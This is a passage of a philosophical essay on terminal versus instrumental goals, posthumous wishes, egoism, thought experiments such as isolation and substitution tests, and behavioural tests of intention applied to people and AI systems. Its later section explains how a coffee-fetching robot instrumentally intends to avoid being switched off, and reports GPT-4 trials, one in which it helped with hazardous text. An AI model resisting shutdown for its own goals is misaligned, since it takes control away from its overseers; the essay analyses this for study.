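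Some behaviour only looks like concern for what happens after one's death. Suppose a man promises his house to whichever nephew visits him most. The nephews visit because they believe him while he is alive, and the later transfer of the house doesn't cause the visits. If he wants only the visits, he doesn't care whether any nephew gets the house, and the argument doesn't apply to him.

### Signs, useful attitudes, afterlives and success

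People can want an event as a sign of something else without wanting it as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test. A good result isn't a means to the patient's health, but we may call it good because it indicates health. Similarly, a man might hope that his post-mortem will show no trace of a hereditary disease, because he wants not to have had it or passed it on. He doesn't want the finding for itself, and he doesn't expect it to cause anything he wants. This is an exception to the first premise, but it applies more to hopes than to plans. The builder has a reason to pay for pipes, but the man has no reason to bribe the pathologist, because a finding he had paid for would be no evidence of his health, and he would be dead before he could learn anything from it.

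Caring about what happens later could also be useful now. Someone who cares about the next century may be more cheerful or have more trusting friends. But these benefits come from having the attitude, not from the thing it is about. Philosophers illustrate the difference with an evil demon who threatens to make you suffer unless you value him for his own sake. You would have a good reason to value him, although there is nothing good about him. If you managed to do what he demanded, you would then value him for his own sake. In the same way, a person who comes to care about the next century because caring cheers her up does then care about it. If she only pretends to care, she has no desire about what happens after her death, so like the man with the nephews she isn't a counterexample.

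Belief in an afterlife changes the case more. A medieval merchant who left money to monks for prayers might have expected the prayers to shorten his time in purgatory. He wanted something after his death as a means to his own later comfort. The conclusion is still true of him, since he would leave purgatory after his death, but his concern was for himself. For the conclusion to bear on the forum dispute, "posthumous" has to mean "after the person has ceased to exist", and the merchant didn't think the prayers would be posthumous in that sense. People who think that death is the end can't explain their concern for what happens afterward as a concern for their own later comfort.

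The doubter would do better to appeal to success. A botanist might spend forty years breeding a tree that resists a blight. If her trees restore the forests after her death, her work will have succeeded. The recovery won't cause anything in her life, and her experiences will be the same whether or not it happens. But it will make it true that she spent those years doing the work that saved the forests. If this is what she wants, she wants a later event for the sake of something about her own earlier life, and the order of causes doesn't prevent that.

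But the breeder doesn't want the recovery for anything it will bring about, so it isn't an instrumental goal. It is part of the success of her work, so the corrected conclusion covers her. What she wants for its own sake still concerns her own work, and another breeder's tree wouldn't do as well, which is much of what the doubter suspected. Whether success after her death would do her any good is a further question. A botanist who wants living forests has a different goal and would welcome the other breeder's tree.

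### The claim that all motives are selfish

The most familiar reply to the argument is that the builder wants only the pleasant expectation that the children will be healthy after her death, and she has that expectation while she is alive. Economists call this sort of satisfaction a warm glow.

The general form of this view is psychological egoism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* defines it as the view that all our ultimate (terminal) desires are egoistic, meaning that they concern only our own benefit. Psychological hedonism is a narrower version, which says that we ultimately want only pleasure or the avoidance of pain. Egoists can agree that people want to help others, but they say a selfish desire always lies behind this. Abraham Lincoln supposedly defended the view after rescuing some piglets from drowning, saying he had done it for his own peace of mind.

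Egoism is a claim about everyone's ultimate desires, so one exception would refute it, even one that isn't altruistic. The encyclopedia cites Bernard Williams's example of a madman whose ultimate desire is for chimpanzees to have a tea party in the cathedral. He doesn't want this for his own enjoyment, and might provide for it in his will. Imaginary cases like the madman and the paperclip maximizer can't refute a claim about real human beings, but they make sense, so egoism doesn't follow simply from what it is to have a goal.

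Some people think it does follow, because everyone acts on their own desires. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, agreed that a person's desires are their own, as is the pleasure of gratifying them. But he said that if this makes every desire self-love, then no creature can act from anything else, and we would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly seeks his own advantage from one who rushes to "certain ruin" out of friendship or revenge.

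Williams also pointed out that satisfying a desire means bringing about what the desire is for, which may happen without anyone *feeling* satisfied. When a posthumous wish is satisfied, the person who had it can't feel satisfied. The builder gets what she wanted when the children are healthy, but by then she can't feel anything. Butler noticed that benevolence as a virtue is gratified by the awareness of trying to do good, while benevolence as a natural affection is gratified only by succeeding. The builder can have the first kind of gratification while she is alive, but not the second.

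Egoists also argue that we have to teach children to care about others by rewarding and punishing them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that there is some evidence that children as young as 14 months help people spontaneously, although it grants that they might be born believing that helping benefits them. Even if every child learned kindness to get sweets, that, like the brother's typhoid, would explain where the desire came from, but an adult who has the desire may no longer expect any sweets.

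### Butler's stone

Butler's best-known argument is that a man would enjoy eating food no more than swallowing a stone if he had no more appetite for one than for the other. The pleasure depends on an earlier desire for the food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism gives a modern example of someone who benefits from playing hockey only because she wants to play for its own sake. The same argument applies to the builder, who likes to think of healthy children in fifty years' time but gets no pleasure from thinking that the river will then contain an even number of pebbles. The natural explanation is that she already wants the children to be healthy and doesn't care about the pebbles.

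Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that Butler shows at most that the *pleasure* comes after the desire. The *expectation* of pleasure might still come before the desire and produce it, which is all that a hedonist needs. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge who used a version of Butler's argument, tried to rule this out by claiming that nobody can expect pleasure from a kind deed until they want to do it. Tilley rejects this version too. It seems possible to expect pleasure from something one doesn't yet want. For example, a man about to retire may take up chess because he expects to become keen on it.

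Tilley concludes that Butler's argument blocks an inference that leads many people to hedonism, though it doesn't refute hedonism itself. It blocks at least the step from "she is pleased when she gets what she wants" to "what she wanted was the pleasure".

Posthumous wishes are a problem for the hedonist. On Tilley's account, hedonists hold that we want things other than pleasure only because we believe that having them would give us pleasure. But the builder believes she will get no pleasure when the children are healthy, because she will be dead. So the hedonist has to say that all her pleasure lies in anticipation. In that case, a comforting false belief about the water system would serve her as well as a real system, and most people don't describe their wishes that way. Still, Butler can't prove that the builder isn't like this. Some pleasures, such as Tilley's examples of a cool breeze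 and a colourful sunset, don't depend on an earlier desire, and the thought of healthy children might please her in the same way.

### The mother and the truck

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes an imaginary philosopher who says that a mother who claims to care about her son's welfare really wants to believe that he is doing well, because this belief makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that she would still be acting because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision.

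Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher has changed the subject. In Yudkowsky's model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. The philosopher first claimed that the mother wants outcomes in which she is in a certain state of mind. When that claim proved hard to defend, he talked instead about what led her to choose the action. Something in a person's mind leads to every choice they make, so this doesn't tell us what she chose the action *for*.

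Suppose the son's survival has a utility of 1 and his death 0, and that he has a 0.9 chance of surviving if his mother pushes him. The expected utility of pushing is then 0.9. The mother uses this figure to choose, but her goal is her son's survival. If her goal were a higher expected utility, she could persuade herself that the push was certain to work, which would raise the figure to 1 without making her son any safer.

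To choose the push, she also has to imagine her son alive, but she aims for a future in which he is alive, not one in which she imagines that he is. She would aim for the second only if her utility function counted her own imagining as an outcome. The forum poster who said that they care now about which future comes to pass was making much the same point, that a person can care during their life about what happens after it.

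This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every goal must be about a state of mind because we use our minds to pursue it. However, it doesn't show that people's utility functions count anything else. The model allows an agent to care only about its own states of mind without making any mistake in its calculations. The story of the truck doesn't settle the matter either. The mother may have acted before she had time to think, or expected to get clear herself. Or she may have thought that a life of grief would be worse for her than dying, which would be a selfish reason to push him. What people want in such cases is an empirical question, which the psychologist Daniel Batson and others have tried to answer with experiments.

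## Take away the consequences in thought: isolation and substitution

The retired builder stopped answering "what for?" when she reached the children's health, but she may have overlooked something she expects their health to bring about. Two thought experiments can check her answer. In the isolation test, she imagines the children's health without its consequences and asks whether she still wants it. In the substitution test, she imagines being offered the suspected further goal in another way and asks whether she still wants the children to be healthy.

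### Imagining a thing without its consequences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore advised people to find out what is good by considering which things they would judge good if those things existed alone, "in absolute isolation". A hedonist would judge only pleasure good in this way. Moore found hedonism not credible, because it implies that a world containing nothing but pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities.

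The method guards against the common mistake of inferring that something is good in itself because we can't do without it. We need banknotes badly, but a universe that contained only banknotes would plainly be worthless.

Taken literally, though, the test is hard to apply to most human goals. Healthy children can't exist alone, since they need air and food. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm first tried to turn Moore's idea into a definition, on which a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness in the world. After Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in the details, he proposed that we contemplate the state without considering its circumstances or consequences, rather than suppose that it exists alone, and ask what attitude towards it would be fitting.

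Chisholm's second version is better for classifying goals if we change it to ask what the person wants, whether or not it is fitting to want it. The builder can picture the children healthy, in an ordinary town, and set aside what their health will lead to, such as their future earnings or her own satisfaction.

Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, isolates the value of biodiversity by imagining a rare species of rodent that has no effect on anything else. Biodiversity may be useful for stable ecosystems, scientific knowledge or human well-being, so a person who wants to protect it may want only those things. The test could go like this:

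1. State what the person wants. A conservationist wants a certain rodent, which lives on one hillside, not to die out.
2. List what she expects this to bring about, including effects on her own feelings and on what other people think of her.
3. Suppose that none of these effects will happen. No other animal depends on the rodent, it has nothing to teach biologists, and she will soon forget that she ever heard of it.
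4. Ask whether she would still give something up for it.

If she would, she seems to want the species to survive for its own sake. If she wouldn't, her concern for biodiversity was probably a concern for things that usually come with it. According to Gloor, such confusions arise because an instrumental value can look terminal when it reliably accompanies a terminal one.

Most errors will occur at the third step. The conservationist may agree that the rodent is useless but still half suspect that it will turn out to cure something, or she may feel a pang out of habit. It helps to specify a sacrifice in the fourth step, because she can vaguely approve without being willing to give anything up. A refusal isn't decisive either, since she may want the whole variety of living things but think that one dull rodent adds very little to it.

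### Things that people value for their history

The conservationist might also say that she cares about the rodent because it is *rare*. Rarity is a relation between this species and others, not a consequence of the rodent's existence, but it also disappears if we imagine the rodent alone in the universe. Isolation can therefore take away more than the consequences it is meant to remove.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, collect several cases like this. People may value a wilderness for its own sake because no human has touched it, or a painting because it is the original. Their best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer who values it because it was hers would have no special interest in an identical dress from the same workshop.

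Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish for a connection with Diana may help cause the admirer's attitude to the dress. But they deny that the admirer therefore wants the dress only as a means to that connection, since someone who idolizes Diana doesn't simply find the dress useful for some purpose. Similarly, her brother's death from typhoid may help cause the builder's concern for the children without making that concern instrumental.

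Kagan's example of Lincoln's pen works in the same way. He grants that the pen would probably have no value as an end without its part in history. Korsgaard adds a substitution. She observes that people who want mink coats won't exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas keep out the cold better. This shows that they want more than warmth, but not that they want the coat for its own sake, because they may want to be admired for looking rich. To find out, we would have to offer them the admiration without the coat.

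Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that none of the three objects in his title can have final value. If the pen is valuable as an end, he says, that is because it was instrumentally valuable when Lincoln signed with it. But a thing is instrumentally valuable because something else is valuable, in this case what the signature brought about. So the pen's value derives from the value of something else, and Tucker takes final value to be value that isn't derived in this way. He makes a similar point about Diana's dress, whose value would be different if she had been a villain.

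Tucker rejects the possible answer that the pen's value depends only *partly* on other things, because the same is true of a knife. A knife is useful partly because of what it can cut and partly because of its own shape, so this answer would make ordinary usefulness a kind of final value. He concludes that the pen, the dress and the coat are better examples of sentimental value, which he distinguishes from final value.

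This may be right as an account of what is valuable. It matters less for classifying goals, because someone can have a reason for caring about a thing without having a further aim. A man may love his stepdaughter because he loves her mother. If he wants the girl to be happy and doesn't expect anything further from her happiness, he still wants it for its own sake.

Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, looks for an account of valuing that doesn't settle such cases in advance. He notes that people value an heirloom only if it belonged to a certain relative, and because that relative matters to them. Yet they cherish it in a way they wouldn't cherish a digital photograph that reminds them of the same person. On Tenen's account, people who value a thing for the sake of something else treat certain considerations as reasons because they want the thing to *contribute* to something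 else. Many heirloom owners seem to have no such desire, so it is reasonable to class their wish to keep the heirloom as terminal, whether or not we also call it sentimental.

### A legacy that someone wants because it is their own

People often want a legacy for its history too. Suppose a woman hopes that the choir she founded forty years ago will outlast her. Her having founded it is part of what she values. If she imagines only some choir singing in some town, she leaves that part out, so she may feel almost nothing and conclude that she doesn't care about choirs for their own sake.

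She should keep her relation to the choir and take away only the consequences. She can suppose that nobody will remember who founded it, that the singers would have been just as happy playing tennis, and that she will never hear how it is doing. If she would still give up something to keep it going, she wants it to continue for its own sake.

She can then separately take away her own relation to the choir, by supposing that it will fold and a rival's equally good choir will survive instead. If this pleases her just as much, having founded the choir was no part of her goal. If she is disappointed, her goal is terminal but partly about herself, like the botanist's wish that her own trees restore the forests.

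Scheffler (2012) describes a more common wish of this kind in *The Afterlife*, two lectures about how other people's lives after our deaths matter to us. Scheffler thinks people want a personal relation to the future. If friends who remember us will still be alive, the future can seem like a party that we have to leave before they do. He says people have similar reasons for hoping that a community or nation will survive, even though they have never met most of its members.

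He considers the objection that wanting to be remembered is silly, because the dead are just as dead whether or not anyone remembers them. He replies that the wish needn't involve any false belief or error of reasoning. But it comforts people while they are alive, and Bob could say that the comfort is all they really want. The isolation test is awkward here, because it is hard to picture a future one cares about without feeling anything about it, so it is easier to offer the comfort on its own.

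### Offering the further end by another route

The substitution test requires a definite proposal about what further end the thing serves. We imagine that the person will get all of that end without the thing, and ask whether they would still give up anything to have the thing as well. The two routes to that end should be equally certain and take equal effort. Otherwise the person may just be choosing the safer or easier one, like a maximizer that rejects the stranger's factory because it may never open.

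Isolation is more useful when nobody has a particular further end in mind, as with the rodent, because it removes all the consequences at once. Substitution is better when somebody has named a further end, or when the thing is too hard to imagine without its usual consequences. Someone who can't imagine health that never lets anyone do anything may still be able to choose between health and another way of doing the same things.

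People sometimes accept a substitute for something they want for its own sake, and sometimes refuse one for something they want only as a means. Tenen gives examples of both. Candace has lost a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. She cares about the ring only because holding it gives her partner joy and a sense of connection with the past. Still, she would refuse any replacement, since no other ring would have this effect. A proper test would offer her something that affected her partner in exactly the same way, perhaps a box of the grandmother's letters. If she then stopped looking for the ring, she wanted it only as a means.

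People can also accept a substitute for something they value for its own sake. Someone who enjoys a song for its own sake may not mind missing it on the radio if it will be on again in a few minutes. The second playing is another instance of what the listener wants, just as one paperclip can replace another in the maximizer's total. So before we conclude anything from someone accepting a substitute, we should check whether it serves a further end or just provides more of the same one.

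### The experience machine

The most famous substitution test concerns the hedonist's claim that people ultimately want only pleasant experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about things other than their experiences.

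Moore had already imagined a similar case, in which a person enjoys beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, although neither the scenery nor the people exist. He made the illusion eternal so that it could never lead to disappointment, and still judged this universe greatly inferior to one in which the person's beliefs were true. He thought this was partly because real people and scenery would be good in themselves, and partly because the false belief made the whole worse.

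But people may refuse Nozick's offer for other reasons, such as distrust of the machine or a preference for the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by reversing the scenario. He asked students to suppose that their lives so far had been a simulation and that they could now leave it. A large majority chose to stay when told that they were really prisoners. They split roughly evenly when told nothing about their real lives, or when told that they were rich artists.

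If contact with reality were all that mattered to the students, nearly everyone would have wanted to leave. Attachment to a familiar life probably explains some of the resistance to Nozick's machine. In later surveys by Dan Weijers, and by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, most people still turned down the original offer. Hindriks and Douven also found that people were much more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, which suggests the tank and wires had put some of them off.

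The reversed scenario shows that a substitution test should be run in both directions where possible, so that a preference for staying put isn't mistaken for a terminal goal. It doesn't show that the hedonist was right, because a student who stays in the simulation may stay for the sake of a sister or a half-finished degree rather than because life there is more pleasant.

Both versions also fail to isolate concern for the world after one's death, because people live with the results whether they plug in or leave. Someone who refuses the machine might care a great deal about living in the real world and not at all about what happens there after they die.

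### A comforting lie at the deathbed

A case about a dying person avoids this problem. Suppose a father has one day to live and must choose between two futures. In the first, he spends the day believing that his children will do well, but they will have miserable lives. In the second, he believes that they will be miserable, but they will do well. He will forget the choice as soon as he makes it.

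If he wants his children to do well only because the thought comforts him, he should choose the first future, which gives him all the comfort he could hope for. If he chooses the second, he gives up a day's peace of mind for something he will never know about. He doesn't have to enter a machine or leave a familiar life, so reluctance to do either can't explain his choice.

The hedonist can still reply that the father rejects the lie because he would feel guilty at the moment of choosing it. We can make this explanation less plausible by giving the father a year to live instead of a day. A moment's guilt would then have to outweigh a year of comfort. Or we can take the choice away from him and have a stranger decide by tossing a coin. If he still hopes for the second future, he isn't trying to avoid guilt about anything he does.

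Some fathers might prefer the lie, especially if their children's lives would be only slightly worse. As with the extra clips from the stranger's factory, we can learn more by changing the size of the difference and seeing when a father switches. A father who accepts a comforting lie when it means one bad holiday for his children, but not when it ruins their health, wants both his own comfort and their welfare.

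Scheffler uses a similar choice on a larger scale. He imagines people who have stopped caring about their activities because they believe that humanity will soon die out. An all-powerful being can make these activities matter to them again either by giving humanity a future again, and with it a justified belief in that future, or by giving the people a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. Scheffler supposes that we wouldn't think these equally good. Those who took the drug would care about their work again, but we would say that they were making a mistake. If he is right, people want the future itself back, not just confidence in it.

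### The end of the world, thirty days later

Scheffler's main thought experiment is the doomsday scenario, in which you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He predicts that most people would feel profound dismay and few would say, "So what? I won't be around to experience it." He infers that things other than our own experiences matter to us. The dismay would itself be an experience, but he argues that we would have nothing to be dismayed about unless the Earth's destruction already mattered to us.

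He also predicts that people would lose interest in many of their projects. A cure for cancer may be a long way off, and it would mainly prevent suffering over many years, so a researcher who expected the asteroid would have much less reason to continue. Political reform, new buildings and protecting the environment would lose their appeal for similar reasons, and fewer people would want children. Yet the same researcher works cheerfully now, although she knows she may die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people after our deaths matters more to us than our own survival.

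The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, and that alone would horrify us. To remove this consequence, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which human beings have become infertile and nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live to old age. Everyone now living will die in the ordinary world too, so the only difference is that no new people will come after them. James describes a world of apathy and despair, where even food, nature and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on these fictional details, but he assumes that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

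The infertility scenario serves as an isolation test because it removes the early deaths of particular people while keeping the absence of future ones. The youngest people would still grow old with nobody to look after them, and Scheffler admits that this gives everyone a selfish reason for alarm. He responds by supposing that well-programmed robots will care for them. He finds it incredible that people could then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths.

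He also considers whether the shock comes only from disappointed expectations, since most of the people in the story grew up thinking that humanity would continue. He doubts that a generation that had always known it was the last would be much better off. He thinks it at least as likely that its members would never have gained confidence in their activities. This is a reasonable guess, but people do adapt to grim facts that they learn early, including their own mortality, and nobody has observed a generation that knew it was the last.

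### Whether people want posterity or their projects

A rival explanation of this dismay is that people want humanity to survive because their present projects would otherwise lose their point. A cancer researcher needs future patients, for example, and a novelist needs future readers. On this reading, they would value posterity instrumentally, as a means to their own projects.

Scheffler replies to part of this by granting that people give up goals they can't achieve, but he finds it striking that they have goals that can be achieved only after they are dead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people care only about their own lifetimes. The researcher may want humanity to survive so that future patients can be cured, but then she wants those patients to be well, and they too will live after her death. On this reading, her concern for humanity's survival is partly instrumental,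 but her concern for events after her death is still partly terminal.

The novelist may be more like the botanist, and want future readers as part of her book's success. In that case she might not care whether humanity survived if people stopped reading.

The claim that posterity matters *more* to us than our own survival also conflates being a condition for other things to matter with being wanted for its own sake. Scheffler supports the claim by saying that other things matter to us only on condition that humanity will continue, but that could be true even if we didn't value humanity's survival for its own sake. He recognises this difficulty and compares the case to a mineral whose absence from our diet made us lose confidence in our pursuits. We wouldn't say that the mineral mattered more to us than our lives. He replies that the cases differ in two ways. The end of humanity would strike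 us as a *reason* why our pursuits mattered less, whereas the missing mineral would merely cause us to lose interest, and humanity's survival also matters to us in its own right. But someone who favours the rival reading denies the second difference, so the comparison can't establish it.

The strength of people's dismay can't show that they value something for its own sake either, because people can also feel strongly about things they value only as means. Tenen points out that a driver who values a car purely as transport may still scowl at it and slam the hood when it breaks down, even with another car at home.

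Scheffler allows that some things would go on mattering in an infertile world, including relief from severe pain and probably friendship. Two commentators on his lectures thought that much more would still matter. Harry Frankfurt argued that people could still value things like music and intellectual work for their own sakes. Susan Wolf suggested that people facing extinction might recover a sense of purpose by caring for one another. She also asked why the end of humanity should make our activities pointless if it comes soon but not if it comes in the distant future. Scheffler had raised this puzzle himself with a scene from the film *Annie Hall*, in which a boy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. He suggested that people don't really know how to think about billions of years.

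These replies count against the claim that our activities depend on posterity, but not against the claim that we want posterity for its own sake, which they may even support. If a pianist in the infertile world still loved playing but was appalled that nobody would be born, the loss of her music couldn't explain why she was appalled.

We could separate the two readings by imagining a case in which people survive but present projects don't. Suppose that everyone on Earth will die out, but a human settlement on a distant planet will flourish for thousands of years. It has never had any contact with us and never will, so none of our research, novels or traditions will reach it. This news should give a good deal of comfort to someone who wants there to be human lives in the future, but none to someone who wants posterity only for the sake of present projects.

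We can also imagine the projects surviving without the people. Suppose no one will be born anywhere, but machines without feelings will finish a mathematician's proof and keep it safe forever. If this consoles her almost completely, she mainly wanted the proof. The first version works for the cancer researcher, but this one doesn't, because a cure with no patients would achieve nothing she wanted.

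A third possibility is that people want *their own* history to continue. Scheffler suggests that we may think of a human life as part of a chain of generations, and that even reading a novel or eating a good meal might mean less to us at the end of the chain. The distant settlement wouldn't help much with that, and he thinks a new species of nonhuman persons on Earth wouldn't either. They might give us some consolation, in his view, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts we would find them as good as human beings.

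The forum poster, who hoped some kind of thinking being would carry on, might disagree with him about this. The paperclip maximizer certainly would, because an infertile world would still satisfy its goal as long as the factories kept running.

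## Guarantee the result and watch the behaviour: experiments on people and AI systems

The isolation and substitution tests rely on what people say they would want in imagined cases, and people can be wrong about this. Another method is to change an agent's real circumstances and see what it does. In the guarantee test, the experimenter makes a result certain whatever the agent does, so an agent that was working for that result no longer has that reason to work.

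Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) make the idea precise in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. By their definition, an agent meant to cause a result if another action would be just as good for the agent were the result guaranteed under that action. For example, a woman who waters her plants to make them grow would be just as happy not to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

The definition separates what an agent means to cause from side effects. A man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the loss of the garage costs him 4, so that the fire leaves him 6 better off. If the payment were certain, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 to him, and he wouldn't light the fire. If instead the car were certain to be destroyed, leaving the garage alone would still be worth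 nothing, and he would light it. So he meant to get the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect. In general, the agent meant to cause a result if

expected utility of what it does ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the result fixed as it would have been.

This test needs refining when people act for several reasons at once. Suppose a woman gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax. Each of these results is worth 4 to her, so giving is worth 12, while the money is worth 6. If her friends were going to be impressed anyway, keeping the money would be worth 10, and she would still give. If the tax relief were certain too, keeping the money would be worth 14, and she would stop. Ward and colleagues look for a set of results just large enough that guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative as good as the action, and they count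 everything in such a set as intended. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but this is never in the set because guaranteeing it makes no difference. An observer who guarantees a single result and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that the result played no part.

The test also can't detect hopes that people have no way to act on. Ward and colleagues prove that, on their definition, agents intend to cause only what they believe their decisions affect. A prisoner may want his country to be at peace after his death, and want this for its own sake, but have no way to help. Guaranteeing peace wouldn't change what he does.

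### Why one guarantee isn't enough

Ward and colleagues also describe a robot that fetches coffee. To do this, it has to get beans, work the espresso machine and avoid being switched off before the coffee arrives. If any of these steps were certain to happen without its help, the robot could skip it. So the robot intends to get the beans and to stay switched on, just as it intends to fetch the coffee.

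Ward and colleagues want this result, since a person who intends an end normally intends the means to it as well. The guarantee test therefore can't distinguish terminal goals from instrumental ones. To do that, we also have to guarantee the further end and see whether the agent still pursues the nearer one. If the coffee is certain to arrive and the robot still resists being switched off, it wants to stay on for some reason other than the coffee.

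For the paperclip maximizer, the nearer result is that its successor exists, and the further end is the clips the successor would make. The table shows what three agents would do if the nearer result were certain, and what they would do if the further end were.

| What the agent wants | The successor will exist anyway | The successor's clips will exist anyway |
|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | stops building | stops building |
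| That its successor exists and thrives | stops building | keeps building |
| To have built a successor itself | keeps building | keeps building |

If a neighbour is certain to build the successor, the maximizer and the agent that cares about its successor will both leave the work to the neighbour. They behave differently only when the clips are guaranteed. The maximizer then spends its remaining years making clips, while the other agent keeps building the successor. The agent in the bottom row wants to build the successor itself, and neither guarantee satisfies that goal.

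We have to set up the guarantee carefully for an agent that always wants more. If a stranger gave the maximizer 5,000 extra clips, it would still build the successor, to get those clips as well. So we have to suppose that there will be as many later clips as the successor would have made, and that building it won't add any.

The clips will be made after the agent has stopped running, but an observer can run this test before then because the agent acts on what it expects. We could test people the same way. We could tell the retired builder that the council will lay the pipes whether or not she leaves money for them, and see if she changes her will. We could then tell her that a vaccine will keep the town's children healthy whatever water they drink.

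However, her reaction fits just as well with the view that she only wants a comforting thought, because believing that the children will be healthy also comforts her. Telling people that a result is certain always gives them both the result, as far as they know, and peace of mind about it. To separate the two, an experiment has to offer the peace of mind without the result, as psychologists have tried to do in experiments on helping.

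### Early trials with AI systems

The definition so far depends on the agent's beliefs and how much it wants things, which an observer usually can't see. Ward and colleagues add a version based only on behaviour, in which the agent meant to cause a result if it acts differently when that result is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an ideal agent that always does what is best in the circumstances and takes an action only when it is strictly better than the alternative. Real systems only approximate this ideal, so Ward and colleagues' applications are best read as demonstrations.

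Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoiding obstacles, to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the right-hand end. An agent trained on such levels still ran to the end when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, changed course. They conclude that the second agent meant to get the coin and the first didn't, though they acknowledge they haven't checked whether the coin was one of several reasons for the first agent's behaviour.

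The first agent's indifference to the coin doesn't show that it wanted to reach the end of the level instead, because a machine that always ran to the right, with no goal, would ignore the coin too. To show that reaching the end was its goal, we would have to guarantee that result, perhaps by starting the agent at the end, and see whether it stopped running.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question and recommended the aspirin if he wasn't allergic. This is some evidence that the first answer was meant to get him medical help. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 treated medical help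 as an end or as a means to his survival.

In another trial, the experimenters instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said "banana", and didn't stop when the user said "apple". When the experimenters then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then moved on. So GPT-4 had picked up an instrumental goal of getting the user to say "monkey". A complete test would also have the user say "banana" straight away and check that GPT-4 stopped trying to get the user to say "monkey".

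In one trial, a user asked GPT-4 for help with a text that contained hazardous information, and it helped. When the user added that he already knew the information, it refused. Its behaviour changed when he was certain to have the information anyway, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had helped him *in order to* give him hazardous knowledge, which is doubtful.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the extra sentence named the subject. They compare this to an old philosophical example in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man didn't mean to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The second explanation is that GPT-4 may have understood the request all along, and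 the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the verdict may be right.

A sentence meant to guarantee a result can also have other effects. If we tell the builder that the council has paid for the pipes, she may also conclude that the council is better run than she thought, and change her will for that reason.

### Whether people help for the other person's sake

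Psychologists applied similar reasoning to people long before this. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism as motivation with the ultimate (terminal) goal of increasing another's welfare. They look for it by running the substitution test, which gives people another way to reach the suspected further end.

They illustrate this with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who is plain but well off. Frank wonders whether she likes him or only wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. After lunch, she finds two concert tickets from her father and walks past Frank to invite John. Nobody could have inferred her goal from the morning alone, because being nice to Frank served both possible goals until the tickets gave her a way to go without him.

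To do the same for helping, a psychologist first has to list the goals a helper might have. The goals on Batson and Shaw's list lead to different predictions about what people would accept instead of helping.

| What the helper ultimately wants | What would serve instead of helping |
|---|---|
| A reward for helping, such as praise or pride | nothing, though a failed attempt may be enough |
| To avoid blame or guilt | someone else's help, or a good excuse |
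| Relief from their own distress | someone else's help, or getting away |
| That the other person is better off | effective help from anybody |

Batson hypothesises that empathy, a feeling of sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, produces the motive in the bottom row. He doesn't claim that all help comes from this motive, or that people who feel empathy have no selfish motives.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and four colleagues tested whether people who help are trying to relieve their own distress. They recruited 44 female students for what seemed to be a study of how people work under unpleasant conditions. Each student watched a recording of an actress playing another young woman, Elaine, but believed she was watching live on closed-circuit television. Elaine appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task.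 She was clearly distressed, and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student might take her place.

The experimenters varied whether students who refused could leave or would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied empathy by giving each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Its answers were either very similar to the student's own or very different. The table shows the percentage of students who agreed to take the shocks.

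| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine seems different) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine seems similar) | 91% | 82% |

Leaving offered the students relief without helping Elaine. Most of the low-empathy students left when they could, which suggests that those who helped when they couldn't leave were mainly trying to relieve their own distress. The high-empathy students helped about as often whether or not they could leave, since the difference between 91% and 82% is only one person in groups of eleven.

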